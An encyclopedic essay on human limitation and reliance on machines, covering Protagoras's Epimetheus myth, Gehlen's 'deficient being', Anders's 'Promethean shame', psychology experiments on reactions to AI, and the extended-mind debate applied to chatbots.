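# Human limitations and dependence on AI

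## Human limits, tools and the question machines raise

Philosophers, psychologists and social scientists study human dependence on machines. They ask what people gain and lose when a device takes over a task, how people should judge their own abilities against the device's, and when they should accept its answer over their own. Philosophers debated versions of the problem about writing in ancient Athens and about industrial machinery in the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the problem because AI systems now do work that people used to think required a trained mind, such as reading medical scans or proving theorems.

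Much of the debate depends on an often unstated inference that if a machine does a task better than people do, people should think less of their own ability, hand the task over, or both. The conclusion may sometimes be right, but it does not follow from the premise alone, because it concerns much more than performance.

### Four questions about a calculator

Suppose a shopkeeper who adds up bills in her head gets one in fifty wrong, and she buys a pocket calculator that correctly adds whatever she types. The calculator is better at adding than she is, but her customers care whether her bills are more accurate with it than without it. If she mistypes a price on one bill in forty, more of her bills will be wrong after she buys it.

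Whether mental arithmetic is still worth her doing is a separate question from who makes fewer mistakes, and it depends on what she wants. She may find it a chore and be glad to drop it. Or she may enjoy it, or want to stay quick enough to notice that a loaf and a pint of milk cannot come to £41.

Another question is whether her worth depends on the skill. If she has prided herself since school on being fast at sums, the calculator may make her feel ashamed. The German philosopher Günther Anders called the shame people feel before the quality of things they have made "Promethean shame". Whether she has reason to feel it depends on what she thinks gives a person value. If it is outperforming whatever else can do the job, she has lost some, but if people have the same worth whether or not they can add, she has no reason to think less of herself. She may well lose income if customers paid her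 for her sums. That is serious, but it doesn't lower her worth as a person.

The last question is whose judgement should settle a disagreement between her and the calculator. If she works out £38.40 in her head and the display shows £34.80, she should go by the display, provided she has typed carefully. But if the customer is short of money this week, it is for her to decide whether to charge the full sum, reduce it or let it wait. The calculator's better record with totals has no bearing on that decision.

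People can also sensibly hand over tasks they do better than the person taking them on, and keep tasks they do worse. An accountant who adds faster than her clerk may still leave the adding to him because her time is worth more on other work, which economists call comparative advantage.

Still, the questions are related. Where only the result counts, as when calculating the load on a bridge, a machine's much better error record is a strong reason to stop doing the sums by hand and accept its figure. That inference depends on an extra premise, that the output is the whole point of the activity. The conclusion about self-respect requires another premise, that a person's worth depends on their rank. These premises are usually harder to establish than the machine's score.

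### The animal Epimetheus forgot

The inference also assumes that the unaided person is the right comparison for the machine. In an old tradition, by contrast, humans are by nature incomplete and depend on what they make to survive. A famous early statement of this view is a story in Plato's *Protagoras*, a fourth-century BC dialogue that W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1924. Protagoras, a professional teacher, tells the story to persuade Socrates that people can learn civic virtue.

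In his telling, Epimetheus has the job of giving each kind of newly made animal some means of survival. Small creatures get wings or burrows, others get hooves or thick hair, and prey animals get plenty of offspring. When he comes to humans, he has nothing left. They are still "naked, unshod, unbedded, unarmed" on the day they must emerge from the earth. His brother Prometheus therefore steals fire and skill in the crafts from the gods Hephaestus and Athena. With these, humans learn to speak and to make houses, clothes, shoes and beds.

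The theft does not save them. While they live scattered, wild beasts kill them, and when they gather in cities for safety, they wrong one another and scatter again. Zeus then sends Hermes to bring them respect and justice. Hermes asks whether to give these to only a few people, as with the crafts, where one doctor serves many laymen. Zeus replies that everyone must have a share, since cities cannot exist if only a few do. Protagoras uses the story to defend the way Athenians take advice. They listen only to experts on matters of craft, but will hear a smith or a cobbler on matters of justice.

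This answer to the question of whose judgement should settle things still has some force. By Protagoras's rule, a machine that surpassed every craftsman would replace the craftsman as adviser but would gain no say over what the city should do. However, even if a city needs everyone to have some sense of justice, it does not follow that everyone has enough of it to judge well. Protagoras insists that people acquire it only through long teaching, from nurses and parents, then schoolmasters, then the laws. On this account, a person can fail to learn civic judgement and presumably can also lose it through neglect.

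### Gehlen's deficient being

Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976), a conservative German philosopher and sociologist, turned the old story into a theory of human nature. Others had already suggested that humans stand out by their weaknesses, but according to *Man as a deficient being*, a short entry from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, Gehlen was the first to build an anthropology around the idea, in *Der Mensch* (1940). He called the human being a *Mängelwesen*, a being of lacks. Grigenti's *Arnold Gehlen* explains that he meant a general lack of specialisation more than the absence of particular organs. In a 1957 lecture in *Anthropologische Forschung*, Gehlen gives the example of a spider, a magpie and a deer living in the same wood. Each notices only what matters to its own kind and responds to it with inborn sureness. Humans have no such ready-made surroundings, so they have to change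 what they find until they can live in it.

They do so by technique, the means and abilities with which people put nature to their own use. Gehlen (1957), in *Die Seele im technischen Zeitalter*, sorts these means by what they do for the body. Some replace organs that humans lack, as weapons do. Others strengthen organs that humans have, as a stone in the hand does by striking harder than a fist. Gehlen puts the microscope and the telephone in this class too. A third kind relieves the body of work, as a cart does by sparing people from dragging loads. An aeroplane does all three, because it replaces the wings humans lack, outdoes every flying animal and spares the traveller effort.

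*Mediating Life* (Honenberger, 2013) presents relief as the structural law that Gehlen finds in all human activity, from the first movements of the hand to speech and thought. Humans take in more impressions and have more impulses than they can act on, and they cope by narrowing them. A child who has learnt to look for one hidden object, for example, has reduced many impressions to a few places worth checking. Institutions such as law, marriage, money and religious custom do the same on a larger scale by settling much of what matters in advance, so that nobody has to keep working it out afresh. Even the Buddha, in Gehlen's example, needed a society that would do the basic work for him and respect what he did instead.

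The sociologist Hans Joas objects that Gehlen overstates how rigid animal instinct is, and so wrongly concludes that humans need rigid institutions in its place. Honenberger grants that Gehlen emphasizes danger and lack at the expense of creativity, but replies that a theory with no concern for protection and need would be at least as bad. That seems fair, since people can need institutions without needing the ones they already have.

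Gehlen already wrote about computers. Following Hermann Schmidt, a German pioneer of control engineering, he distinguishes three stages of technique. With a tool, the worker supplies both the force and the thought. A powered machine takes over the force, and an automaton makes the worker's thought unnecessary as well. Gehlen notes that electronic calculators can solve differential and integral equations better and faster than people can. On his theory this would hardly be a humiliation, because tools are partly meant to outdo the body. A hammer, for example, is useful because it strikes harder than a fist. He also warns against making too much of the likeness between self-regulating devices and living bodies, because sharing a form of process does not make them the same kind of thing.

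The automaton raises a difficulty that the hammer did not, because swinging a hammer still exercises arm and eye, while an automaton leaves its owner nothing to exercise unless the freed attention goes to something else. Gehlen quotes the physiologist R. Wagner's idea that routine frees the cerebral cortex for rarer and more demanding work. Whether people spend their freed attention that way is an empirical question that cannot be settled by Gehlen's theory.

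### Deficient by whose standard?

Many critics have replied that human biology is unspecialised rather than deficient, and that a body suited to many environments is no worse than a body suited to one. Alonso Fernández (2018) goes further in *Reflexiones en torno a la idea del hombre como ser carencial*, which traces the idea of human deficiency from Plato to Gehlen and beyond. If humans are deficient because they lack a tiger's claws, then tigers are deficient because they lack hands. Bare skin, which Gehlen lists as a lack, is also an organ of fine touch and expression. Alonso Fernández also doubts that humans are unspecialised, since a large brain is a specialisation like any other. He argues, as does the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, that a creature unfit for life would have died out. Sloterdijk reverses Gehlen's phrase and calls the human being a being of luxury.

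This criticism is right about the strong form of Gehlen's thesis. Gehlen said that "deficient" describes humans only in comparison with other animals, but, as Alonso Fernández observes, he repeated the phrase so often that it became his central idea. A narrower version of the thesis survives, because human infants are helpless. Drawing on work in human evolution, Alonso Fernández reports that they are born almost a year early by zoological standards, with a brain about 28 per cent of its adult size, and survive only because adults with language and families look after them. Nobody becomes a capable adult without other people and a stock of learned techniques. Without everything that comes from teachers and tools, there would be very little human performance to compare with a machine's.

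The tiger is a warning about machines as well. Gehlen thought that people can understand themselves only through something non-human, by likening themselves to it and then marking the difference. Gods and animals have served this purpose, and a calculator can too. A shopkeeper who feels stupid beside a calculator is measuring herself by what calculators are for. But while no human being ever needed to be a tiger, she needed correct totals before she owned the calculator, so she does worse by her own standard. The objection to Gehlen gives her a reason not to think less of herself, but no reason to trust her sums.

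### Five terms

Finitude is the condition of being limited in knowledge, strength, time and life, and of needing others. For example, a doctor cannot read every trial in her own field, however well trained she is, and has to trust colleagues who have read some of the rest. Finitude need not be a misfortune, and the papal encyclical of 2026 treats human limits as a good. Capacity is what a person can do or understand, as distinct from how one performance compares with another's. When a better translation program comes out, someone who reads French well drops in rank but still reads it just as well.

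Reliance, dependence and deference are different ways of using help, and a driver with satellite navigation can show all three. Reliance means using a tool or another person for a task one could still do alone, perhaps less well. The driver relies on the device when she could cross the city from memory but finds the device easier. Dependence begins when she can no longer make the journey acceptably without it, which she may discover only when the battery dies. Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without having been convinced by the reasons for it. She defers when she turns left on the device's instruction without knowing why left is better.

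Dependence and deference do not always go together. A short-sighted reader depends on her glasses but does not defer to them, because they make no judgements. A walker with a good map may ask the way at a village shop and defer completely to the answer without depending on it, since the map also shows the way. Dependence is not bad in itself. The humans in Protagoras's story depend on fire, and few people today could make their own shoes. Dependence becomes a worry when the help can fail or go wrong and nobody has kept enough skill to notice.

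### What "better" measures

By autumn 2026, AI systems outperform nearly everyone at board games such as Go and at many mathematical and programming problems with checkable answers, and they have begun to produce new mathematics. They are less dependable on long, loosely defined work, where somebody has to choose the problem, notice mistaken instructions and stay within what the client allowed. The design of the test can change any such ranking. A system may make smaller errors than people on average, yet have a larger worst error. The result also depends on the time and tools each side may use, and on whether the human is an ordinary adult, a specialist, or a specialist using the same system. Gehlen had already made a comparison of this kind when he remarked that calculators beat people at solving equations, on speed and accuracy. That comparison took the equations as given and left out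 the physicist's job of choosing them and judging whether they described the thing under study.

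## Günther Anders on shame before machines

Günther Anders (1902–1992) thought that people felt small beside machines such as calculators, and that this feeling was new. Gehlen wrote about the same machines in the same decade, but on his theory people have no reason to feel this way. Born Günther Stern to a German-Jewish family, Anders studied under the philosophers Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger, fled to Paris in 1933 and then to the United States, and settled in Vienna in 1950. His idea of Promethean shame comes from the first essay of his main work, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (Anders, 1956), which he presents as a study of the soul in the second industrial revolution. Christopher John Müller's English translation, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, came out only in 2025.

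### The man who hid his hands

The essay begins with diary entries from California. On 11 March 1942 Anders joined a guided tour of a newly opened technical exhibition with a companion he calls T., who behaved so oddly that Anders watched him instead of the machines. Whenever one of the more complicated machines started to run, T. lowered his eyes and went quiet. He kept his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such heavy, clumsy tools among such refined machines. He did not speak again until long after the tour. T. was a visitor, and the diary does not mention any threat to his job, though some retellings set the scene among factory workers.

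Anders then drops the "as if" and says that T. really was ashamed. T.'s silence is weak evidence for this. Anders doesn't report asking him what he felt, and a visitor who was bored or impressed might have looked the same. Anders even treats the silence as further evidence, on the grounds that people show shame by hiding.

When Anders read the entries aloud, a listener objected that they had never seen this kind of shame. Anders replied that ashamed people also hide their shame, sometimes by acting indifferent or brazen, like someone who wears a torn dress as though it had no tear. This is perceptive, but it makes his claim hard to test. If both silence and brazenness count as signs of shame, it is unclear what T. could have done at the exhibition to show that he felt none.

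### Born and not made

On Anders's account, T. is ashamed mainly of where he comes from, rather than of doing any particular thing badly. Engineers planned the machines down to the last detail, whereas T. came from procreation and birth, which nobody calculated. His clumsy hands are only a result of this lowly origin. Anders likens the shame to the embarrassment T.'s ancestors might have felt before people of higher rank.

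Anders sees this as a reversal of an older pride. The self-made man of the nineteenth century wanted to owe everything to himself. T. would also like to be something made, but only because he thinks made things rank above him. Anders calls this a confusion of maker and made, Augustine's phrase for worshipping a created thing in place of its creator. Anders considers the shame a degrading mistake because it gives machines an honour that he thinks T. owes to human beings.

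This shame differs from envy. An envious person wants what someone else has and may well think he deserves it more. T. has accepted that the machines are better, and Anders writes that T. despises himself as the things would despise him if they could. The shame also differs from fear, because a person can feel it before a machine that will never hurt him or take his work. In practice the feelings mix. When a man sees a computer at work for the first time, Anders says, it "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame".

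Another listener objected that this was only the familiar problem of reification, in which people become like things. Anders answered that T. was upset because he was *not* a thing. He therefore rejected the name "thing-shame", which he had first considered. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, nevertheless uses it for one of the stages of reification he finds in Anders. In the later stages, according to Anders, people accept that things are superior and see their own difference from things as a defect. Eventually this judgement becomes so habitual that they simply feel it.

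### Fitting the body to the machine

Gehlen holds that tools make up for what the body lacks, whereas Anders collects cases in which people try to change the body to suit their tools. He reports that an American air force instructor told his cadets that the human being was a "faulty construction". Anders replies that only someone who already thinks of people as constructions could call them faulty ones. He takes the remark to be less about the body's strength or speed than about its rigidity. Engineers can rebuild an aircraft for each new task, but a pilot's body is much the same as a cave dweller's. Anders updates the Greek myth so that Icarus falls because his body fails rather than his wings.

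The remedy at the time was "human engineering". Researchers put a person in a low-pressure chamber, a freezing chamber or a centrifuge and found the conditions he could only just bear. They trained him until he could bear them fairly well, then made them harsher. Anders compares these trials to initiation rites, with the machines as the adults whose company the candidate hopes to join. The ideal product would be someone who consists of a single trained performance, such as making a particular movement at a given altitude within a given reaction time.

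The practice was real, but a pilot could train in a pressure chamber just to stay conscious at high altitude, without feeling inferior to his aircraft. Another of Anders's examples is weaker still. He claims that women in his day felt presentable only when their nails had the same dead polish as the appliances they handled, but people painted their nails and faces long before such appliances existed.

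### Making and imagining

Anders attributes this shame to what he calls the Promethean gap, the growing distance between human beings and their products. People's power to make things has outrun their ability to imagine the consequences, respond to them with adequate feeling and take responsibility for them. The body lags furthest behind. He writes that people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do, and can kill hundreds of thousands from the air but cannot mourn them. He cites press reports about an American bomber pilot who tried after the war to grasp what he had done, failed, and withdrew to a monastery, where he said after a year that he still didn't understand.

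Shame concerns only the distance between the machine and the body, where people feel too much about a shortfall that harms nobody, whereas with the bomb they feel too little about an enormous harm. Someone could have either problem without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for both. The claim about imagination and feeling is easier to accept. Nobody can mourn a hundred thousand strangers the way most people can mourn a friend, and recognizing this doesn't require guessing what a silent man felt.

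Anders thinks production may require something impossible of people, so he doesn't conclude that feeling should simply speed up to match it. He wants philosophers to map the limits of imagination, feeling and responsibility as well as those of reason.

The gap also affects whose judgement people accept. Fuchs recounts Anders's story that General Douglas MacArthur used a computer to calculate whether the United States should intervene in Korea. The operators could enter only what they could express in numbers, so they entered human deaths and ruined countries as figures of profit or loss. The story shows a risk of deferring to a calculation, which may be correct for the data entered but still omit what matters most.

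### Does the shame make sense?

Anders rejects the most obvious objection, that people should be proud of the machines because people made them. He estimates that 99 per cent of people had no part in making the new machines. Even factory workers cannot be proud, he argues, because each carries out such a small step that none of their own skill is visible in the product. Most people first see machines for sale in shops, and they cannot afford many of them.

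Anders has a good answer to the claim that everybody should feel proud, but it gives nobody a reason to feel ashamed. People who did not help design computers were also not trying to be computers, and nobody is at fault for having been born. The machine's precision, like the tiger's claws in Alonso Fernández's reply to Gehlen, is a standard taken from something that isn't human. Language models also complicate Anders's answer, because companies train them on text that a great many people wrote. A novelist may recognise something of her own in a model's output and feel proud, or angry that nobody asked her permission.

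It is harder to say whether the feeling is common, partly because Anders admits that he exaggerates. He argues that some changes in people are too faint to see otherwise, so he describes a tendency as if it had already reached its end point. He compares this method to using a microscope or a telescope, but a second observer can check what a microscope shows, and Anders offers no comparable check on his reading of T. His essay is better treated as a suggestion about what to look for than as a finding about how many people feel it.

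Traces of this shame appear elsewhere. *The Promethean Gap*, an article on modernist art, describes people across the political spectrum abasing themselves before machines and aspiring to be like them, such as the Italian futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti and the Soviet film-maker Dziga Vertov. So T. was not entirely alone, though avant-garde artists are hardly representative of the public.

Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects from the left that Anders blames mechanisation for the shame and neglects capitalism. Dawsey asks what becomes of the conflict between workers and owners if everyone suffers from the same failure to keep up with technology. A translator, for example, may feel ashamed beside a translation program because her agency has halved her rate, and a better contract might help her more than a better theory of human nature. Anders thought that these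 problems affect every class, and that it was absurd to separate a middle-class atom bomb problem from a working-class one. He was right about the bomb, which kills people of both classes, but his argument works less well for a program that makes its owner richer and the translator poorer.

### Anders and artificial intelligence

The writer Nicholas Carr, quoted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame*, considers the sentence about the first sight of a computer one of the more perceptive descriptions of how people now confront generative AI. Fuchs finds the wish to become a machine in post-humanism, especially in the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil, who expects tiny robots to repair the body and machines to take over skills and knowledge from human brains. Kurzweil does speak of re-engineering every organ, but one of his stated aims is to reverse ageing, and people can want to live longer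 without feeling inferior to a computer.

Other readers of Anders focus more on the gap than on the shame. *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019) argues that people must exercise their moral imagination or their capacity for responsibility will atrophy as technology mediates more of their lives. Political Theology also stresses Anders's warning about machines that relieve people of moral decisions. This use of Anders seems easier to defend, because people who hand a decision to an AI system can lose control of it whether or not they feel ashamed.

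### What people do when they learn what AI can do

None of these writers measured anyone's feelings, but psychologists have since run experiments that bear on Anders's claim, mostly without him in mind. The best known come from Santoro and Monin, who were both at Stanford University. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023), they became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. They noticed that people discussing such milestones often sounded defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do.

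Santoro and Monin listed twenty human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and doing computations. The other ten were distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to rate the shared attributes lower, but these readers did not.

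Santoro and Monin call this shift the "AI effect". It appeared across four experiments with nearly 5,000 people, and telling participants that AI was improving was enough to produce it. Their summary gives the direction of the shift but not its size, so the name is not evidence that people greatly changed their idea of humanity after reading one article.

T. adopted the machines' standard and fell short of it, but the people in these experiments put more weight on standards that machines still fail to meet. Anders might have called this shame in disguise, but then his theory would fit any result. A preliminary survey gives a more direct reason to doubt that they were ashamed. Its 200 respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty attributes, even computation. People who believe that have not accepted the machine's superiority, and Anders's account starts from that acceptance.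 Santoro and Monin ran the experiments before ChatGPT became widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened at all.

People also defend what they see as uniquely human when they judge art. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research by Kobe Millet and colleagues in which people who strongly believed that only humans can be creative were more likely to rate AI-made art lower, and felt less awe when viewing it.

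A machine's superiority may raise people's view of humanity. Dolan (2025) reports on experiments in the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* in which people who saw robots or virtual assistants with strong emotional abilities came to see other humans as less human. One study used an emotional, dancing robot. According to PsyPost, when the researchers also gave the robot superhuman powers such as X-ray vision, participants saw people as *more* human. These results suggest that machines resembling us are a greater danger than superior ones, at least to how we see other people, whereas Anders would have expected the superior machine to do the most damage. The study did not measure how participants saw themselves.

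Anders gets more support from experiments on how people behave when a machine judges them. In one of the 2025 studies in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2,321 participants ranked attributes to present themselves to an assessor. Those who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical than those who expected a human one, which resembles the imitation of machines that Anders described. The effect was small (r = 0.10), and it disappeared in a third group, whom the researchers had prompted to question the assumption that AI favors analytical traits. Participants seem to have been guessing what the assessor wanted, as job applicants do with human interviewers, whereas T. had nobody to impress at the exhibition.

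Evidence on self-esteem is thin. Psychologists have long known that people judge their abilities partly by comparing themselves with others who do better. *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, which applies this idea to journalism and communication students, notes that the effects of such comparisons vary, and that self-evaluation can suffer when people dwell on their disadvantage. A 2026 experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, measured self-esteem in 52 people who both chatted with a friendly AI and kept a journal. Their average score was 2.63 after the chats and 2.72 after journaling (d = −0.29). A Bayesian analysis gave a Bayes factor of 1.06, so the data barely favour a real difference over none. Even if the difference is real, journaling may have raised self-esteem without the chats lowering it. The participants were also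 not competing with the AI, so the experiment cannot show how losing to a machine affects people.

Anders also thought that machines seem alien and superior to people who had no part in making them. Tully (2025) partly supports this, showing that people who know less about AI are more likely to find its human-like performances magical. However, they are also more willing to use it, which is not how T. behaved.

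People often rank the machine below the human when they consider who or what did a piece of work. In *When AI Does the Work*, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed public health slogans to representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands, randomly crediting the same slogans to an AI system or a human professional. Participants who thought an AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful. Since the slogans were identical, superior performance by the machine cannot explain this loss of meaning. T. looked up to things because they were made and not born, but in this study a machine origin counted against the work.

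*Made in the Image of the Creator* (2026) compares creative work that people do alone with work they do with AI assistance. Participants reported more shame and disgust about the AI-assisted work, and the difference was larger when they met the AI-assisted condition first. The study covered countries where many people are sceptical of AI, and according to the paper, the effects might weaken or reverse in places such as China or Indonesia. The participants were ashamed of having let a machine do part of their work, whereas the shame Anders described in T. was about being human among machines.

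## Writing, notebooks and the extended mind

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a notebook, used in the right way, is part of its owner's mind. They reject the assumption that a tool's part of the work is not really the user's own. An Egyptian king makes that assumption about writing in Plato's *Phaedrus*, and so do people who are ashamed of letting a machine do part of their work. If Clark and Chalmers are right, some of what looks like dependence on tools is just people using their own minds. It is less clear whether anyone can use a chatbot as part of their mind.

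### Theuth and Thamus

Late in Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth shows his inventions to King Thamus and recommends writing as an "elixir of memory and wisdom". Thamus replies that the inventor of an art is not the one to judge its effects on users, and that Theuth's fondness for writing has misled him. He says that people who write things down will rely on external marks, stop practising their memory and grow forgetful. He adds that people who read a great deal without a teacher will seem wise while knowing very little, which will also make them hard to get along with.

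Thamus's charge about memory has proved right in a narrow sense. Performers in Plato's Greece recited Homer by heart, and few people in literate societies could do that now, because few have reason to practise. But this doesn't show that writing weakened their minds in general. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out that hardly anyone believes literacy has diminished human thought. They also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving. Writing and calculators both allow cognitive offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to something outside the head. A well-known 2011 study seemed to support Thamus's charge in the case of the internet, reporting that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up. Margondai and colleagues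 note that parts of that study have repeatedly failed to replicate.

The charge about false wisdom depends on how people read. Socrates compares written words to figures in a painting, which look alive but stay silent when questioned. A text cannot choose its readers or correct them when they misunderstand it, and a reader can mistake having read a book for understanding its subject. But Socrates allows that writing can remind people of what they already know, and he approves of storing up reminders for a forgetful old age. Readers can also learn more from a text than he allows. A student who works through every proof in a geometry book ends up knowing geometry, even without a teacher.

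The complaint that writing can't answer questions doesn't apply to a chatbot, which can answer them and explain the same point in several ways. But a chatbot may make it easier to appear wise. Earlier tools stored information and did calculations while people still composed their own thoughts, whereas a chatbot can compose those too. Margondai and colleagues think this might make AI an exception to the reassuring record of older tools, though they call the idea a hypothesis with limited early support.

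### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in her imagination or press a button to rotate it on the screen. In the research they cite, a 90-degree rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise have to work out in their imagination. If a player had a brain implant that rotated shapes as fast as the button, most people would probably call the implant's work part of her thinking. The button differs from the implant mainly in being outside her skull.

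The general rule behind this comparison is the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of the thinking if it does a job that we would readily count as thinking "were it done in the head".

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to belief. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

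A critic could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step, as if we explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs even though only their notebooks differ.

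Inga keeps her beliefs when she is asleep or drunk, so Otto doesn't lose his just because someone might steal his notebook or because he can't read it in the shower. A more serious difference is that Inga's memories adjust to one another. If she learns that the museum has moved, she will probably also stop planning to have lunch at the café next door, whereas Otto has to find and correct each entry himself. His notebook is therefore a poor memory, but it can still hold beliefs.

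Clark and Chalmers don't extend the mind to everything a person consults. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good case:

- Otto rarely acts on a matter without consulting the notebook if it has something relevant in it.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did.

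Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the last feature, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever noticing. As a case loses these features, it becomes less natural to speak of belief. A tourist who opens a guidebook once does not already believe everything in it. According to a footnote, the two philosophers' names appear in order of how strongly each believed the thesis, with Clark's first.

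### Remembering in an unusual place

Thamus complained that people would trust marks that are no part of themselves. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, this complaint does not apply to him. He can still remember the address, but the memory is stored in an unusual place. Likewise, a shopkeeper who always has a calculator to hand could say that she is good at adding. Testing her without it would be a bit like testing Inga's memory when Inga is drunk.

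The extended mind view gives people a reason not to be ashamed of their tools, but it doesn't make the tools safer to rely on. If Otto loses his notebook, he can no longer find the museum. On this view the loss is worse than it first seemed, because he has lost part of his memory.

An extended mind need not depend on its tools, though. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, imagine that Inga uses a notebook exactly as Otto does, although she could have remembered the address. They see no reason why her ability to remember it should stop the notebook from counting as part of her memory. Similarly, people who use pen and paper to multiply 777 by 999 can sometimes do it in their heads. So the extended mind thesis is not a reason to let unaided skills lapse.

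### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of confusing things that are connected to a thinker with things that are part of the thinker's mind, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. The paper opens with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. A nerve is coupled to the muscle it contracts, but it is not part of the muscle. In the same way, a notebook might supply Otto's mind with information without being part of it.

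The nerve is a good counterexample to the claim that a close connection is enough. But the argument about Otto also claims that the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, whereas a nerve does not do a muscle's job. Adams and Aizawa say that, by Clark's reasoning, a rock would be part of your memory if you always carried it, used it a lot and trusted it. A rock, however, doesn't contain information, such as addresses, that Otto could look up.

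Their positive proposal is harder to answer. They hold that thinking must involve "non-derived content", meaning representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning because of how English speakers use them, whereas nobody agreed on what a pattern of firing neurons should mean. Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that the two sides are largely talking past each other. He points to someone who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets. The circles have a conventional meaning, yet picturing them is surely thinking.

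Adams and Aizawa answer that convention fixes the meaning of circles on paper but not of the mental picture. They observe that nobody could picture a car before someone invented cars, but that no convention makes the picture a picture of a car. That seems right about mental pictures, but it doesn't settle Otto's case, because they also say that a thinking process need not consist entirely of non-derived content. When Otto reads his notebook, part of the process happens in his brain, which has plenty of non-derived content. They would have to show that the notebook's part is a separate process, and the joke about the pencil does not show that.

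Adams and Aizawa also argue from evidence that brains handle information differently from tools. Their examples include using language and recognising faces in varied conditions, which brains can do but devices such as DVD players and mobile phones could not. Computers now do both, so these abilities no longer separate brains from machines. The underlying processes may still differ, as Adams and Aizawa would insist, but the parity principle requires only that the job be the same.

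### Who gets the credit

Clark and Chalmers write that when people think with the help of things around them, we should spread the "epistemic credit". They mean that the tool's contribution counts as part of the thinking. This idea is harder to apply to credit in the ordinary sense of praise for a success. Suppose a student hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote. If the chatbot is part of her mind, it seems that she wrote the essay and her teacher has no reason to object.

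A defender could say that her chatbot fails the conditions for being part of her mind, but the teacher would still have a complaint if it met them, because having something in your mind is not enough to earn credit for it. A student who memorises a friend's essay and writes it out in an exam has every word in her own head, but deserves no praise for the argument. A carpenter deserves praise for a straight cut even though his saw is not part of him. Credit depends on how much of the success is due to the person's own ability and effort. The shopkeeper earns some credit for typing the prices correctly and noticing an absurd total, but very little for the addition.

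Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coin the word "midtended" for creation that lies between what a person intends internally and what extends into her surroundings. The word would fit the work of a novelist who asks a chatbot for ten opening scenes, rejects nine and finds in the tenth an idea that she spends a year developing. It would be as misleading to say that the chatbot wrote the novel as to say that the idea was entirely hers.

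### A chatbot in place of the notebook

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. That roughly describes a person who now takes every question to a chatbot.

**Constant use.** Few people use chatbots as constantly as Otto uses his notebook. A survey cited by Margondai and colleagues found that 31 per cent of American adults interact with AI several times a day, which still leaves them making most of their decisions without it. But a programmer might rarely write code without consulting a chatbot, even if she never asks it about anything else. That could be enough for the chatbot to count as part of her mind, since Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about his favourite meals and nothing more.

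A chatbot seems to do well on easy access, since it is usually on a phone in the user's pocket and answers plain questions within seconds. However, Otto finds the same address every time he opens his notebook, while a chatbot composes a fresh answer that may change with the wording of the question. This sameness, which Socrates disliked in written words, is a great advantage for Otto, because an entry that changed whenever he looked at it could hardly be a settled belief.

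Access can also depend on technical choices that the user never sees. Smart and colleagues built Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy by searching 58 of his publications and passing the closest matches to a language model. When they asked it about Clark's cat, Lolo, the search found the mention of the cat if they had divided the texts into paragraphs, but missed it if they had used longer sections.

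Otto automatically accepts what is written in his notebook. Margondai and colleagues argue that people shouldn't trust chatbots in the same way, because chatbots tend to express high confidence whether or not they are right. They conclude that a well-used chatbot is "consulted, not extended". The studies behind this argument tested models that have since been surpassed, but users still have reason to check a chatbot's answers as long as some are wrong and look just like the correct ones.

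Many people don't check, so they meet the condition. Oddly, this gives careless users a better claim to an extended mind than careful ones. This result can be avoided by dropping the condition, as in the idea of "AI extenders" that Margondai and colleagues prefer. But then a chatbot starts to look like an adviser, and Clark himself contrasts the trust people place in their own memory with the scrutiny they give to other people's opinions.

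Socrates tells Phaedrus that people in earlier times were happy to listen to an oak or a rock as long as it told the truth. This works for listeners who can recognise the truth when they hear it, but others have to ask how reliable the source is.

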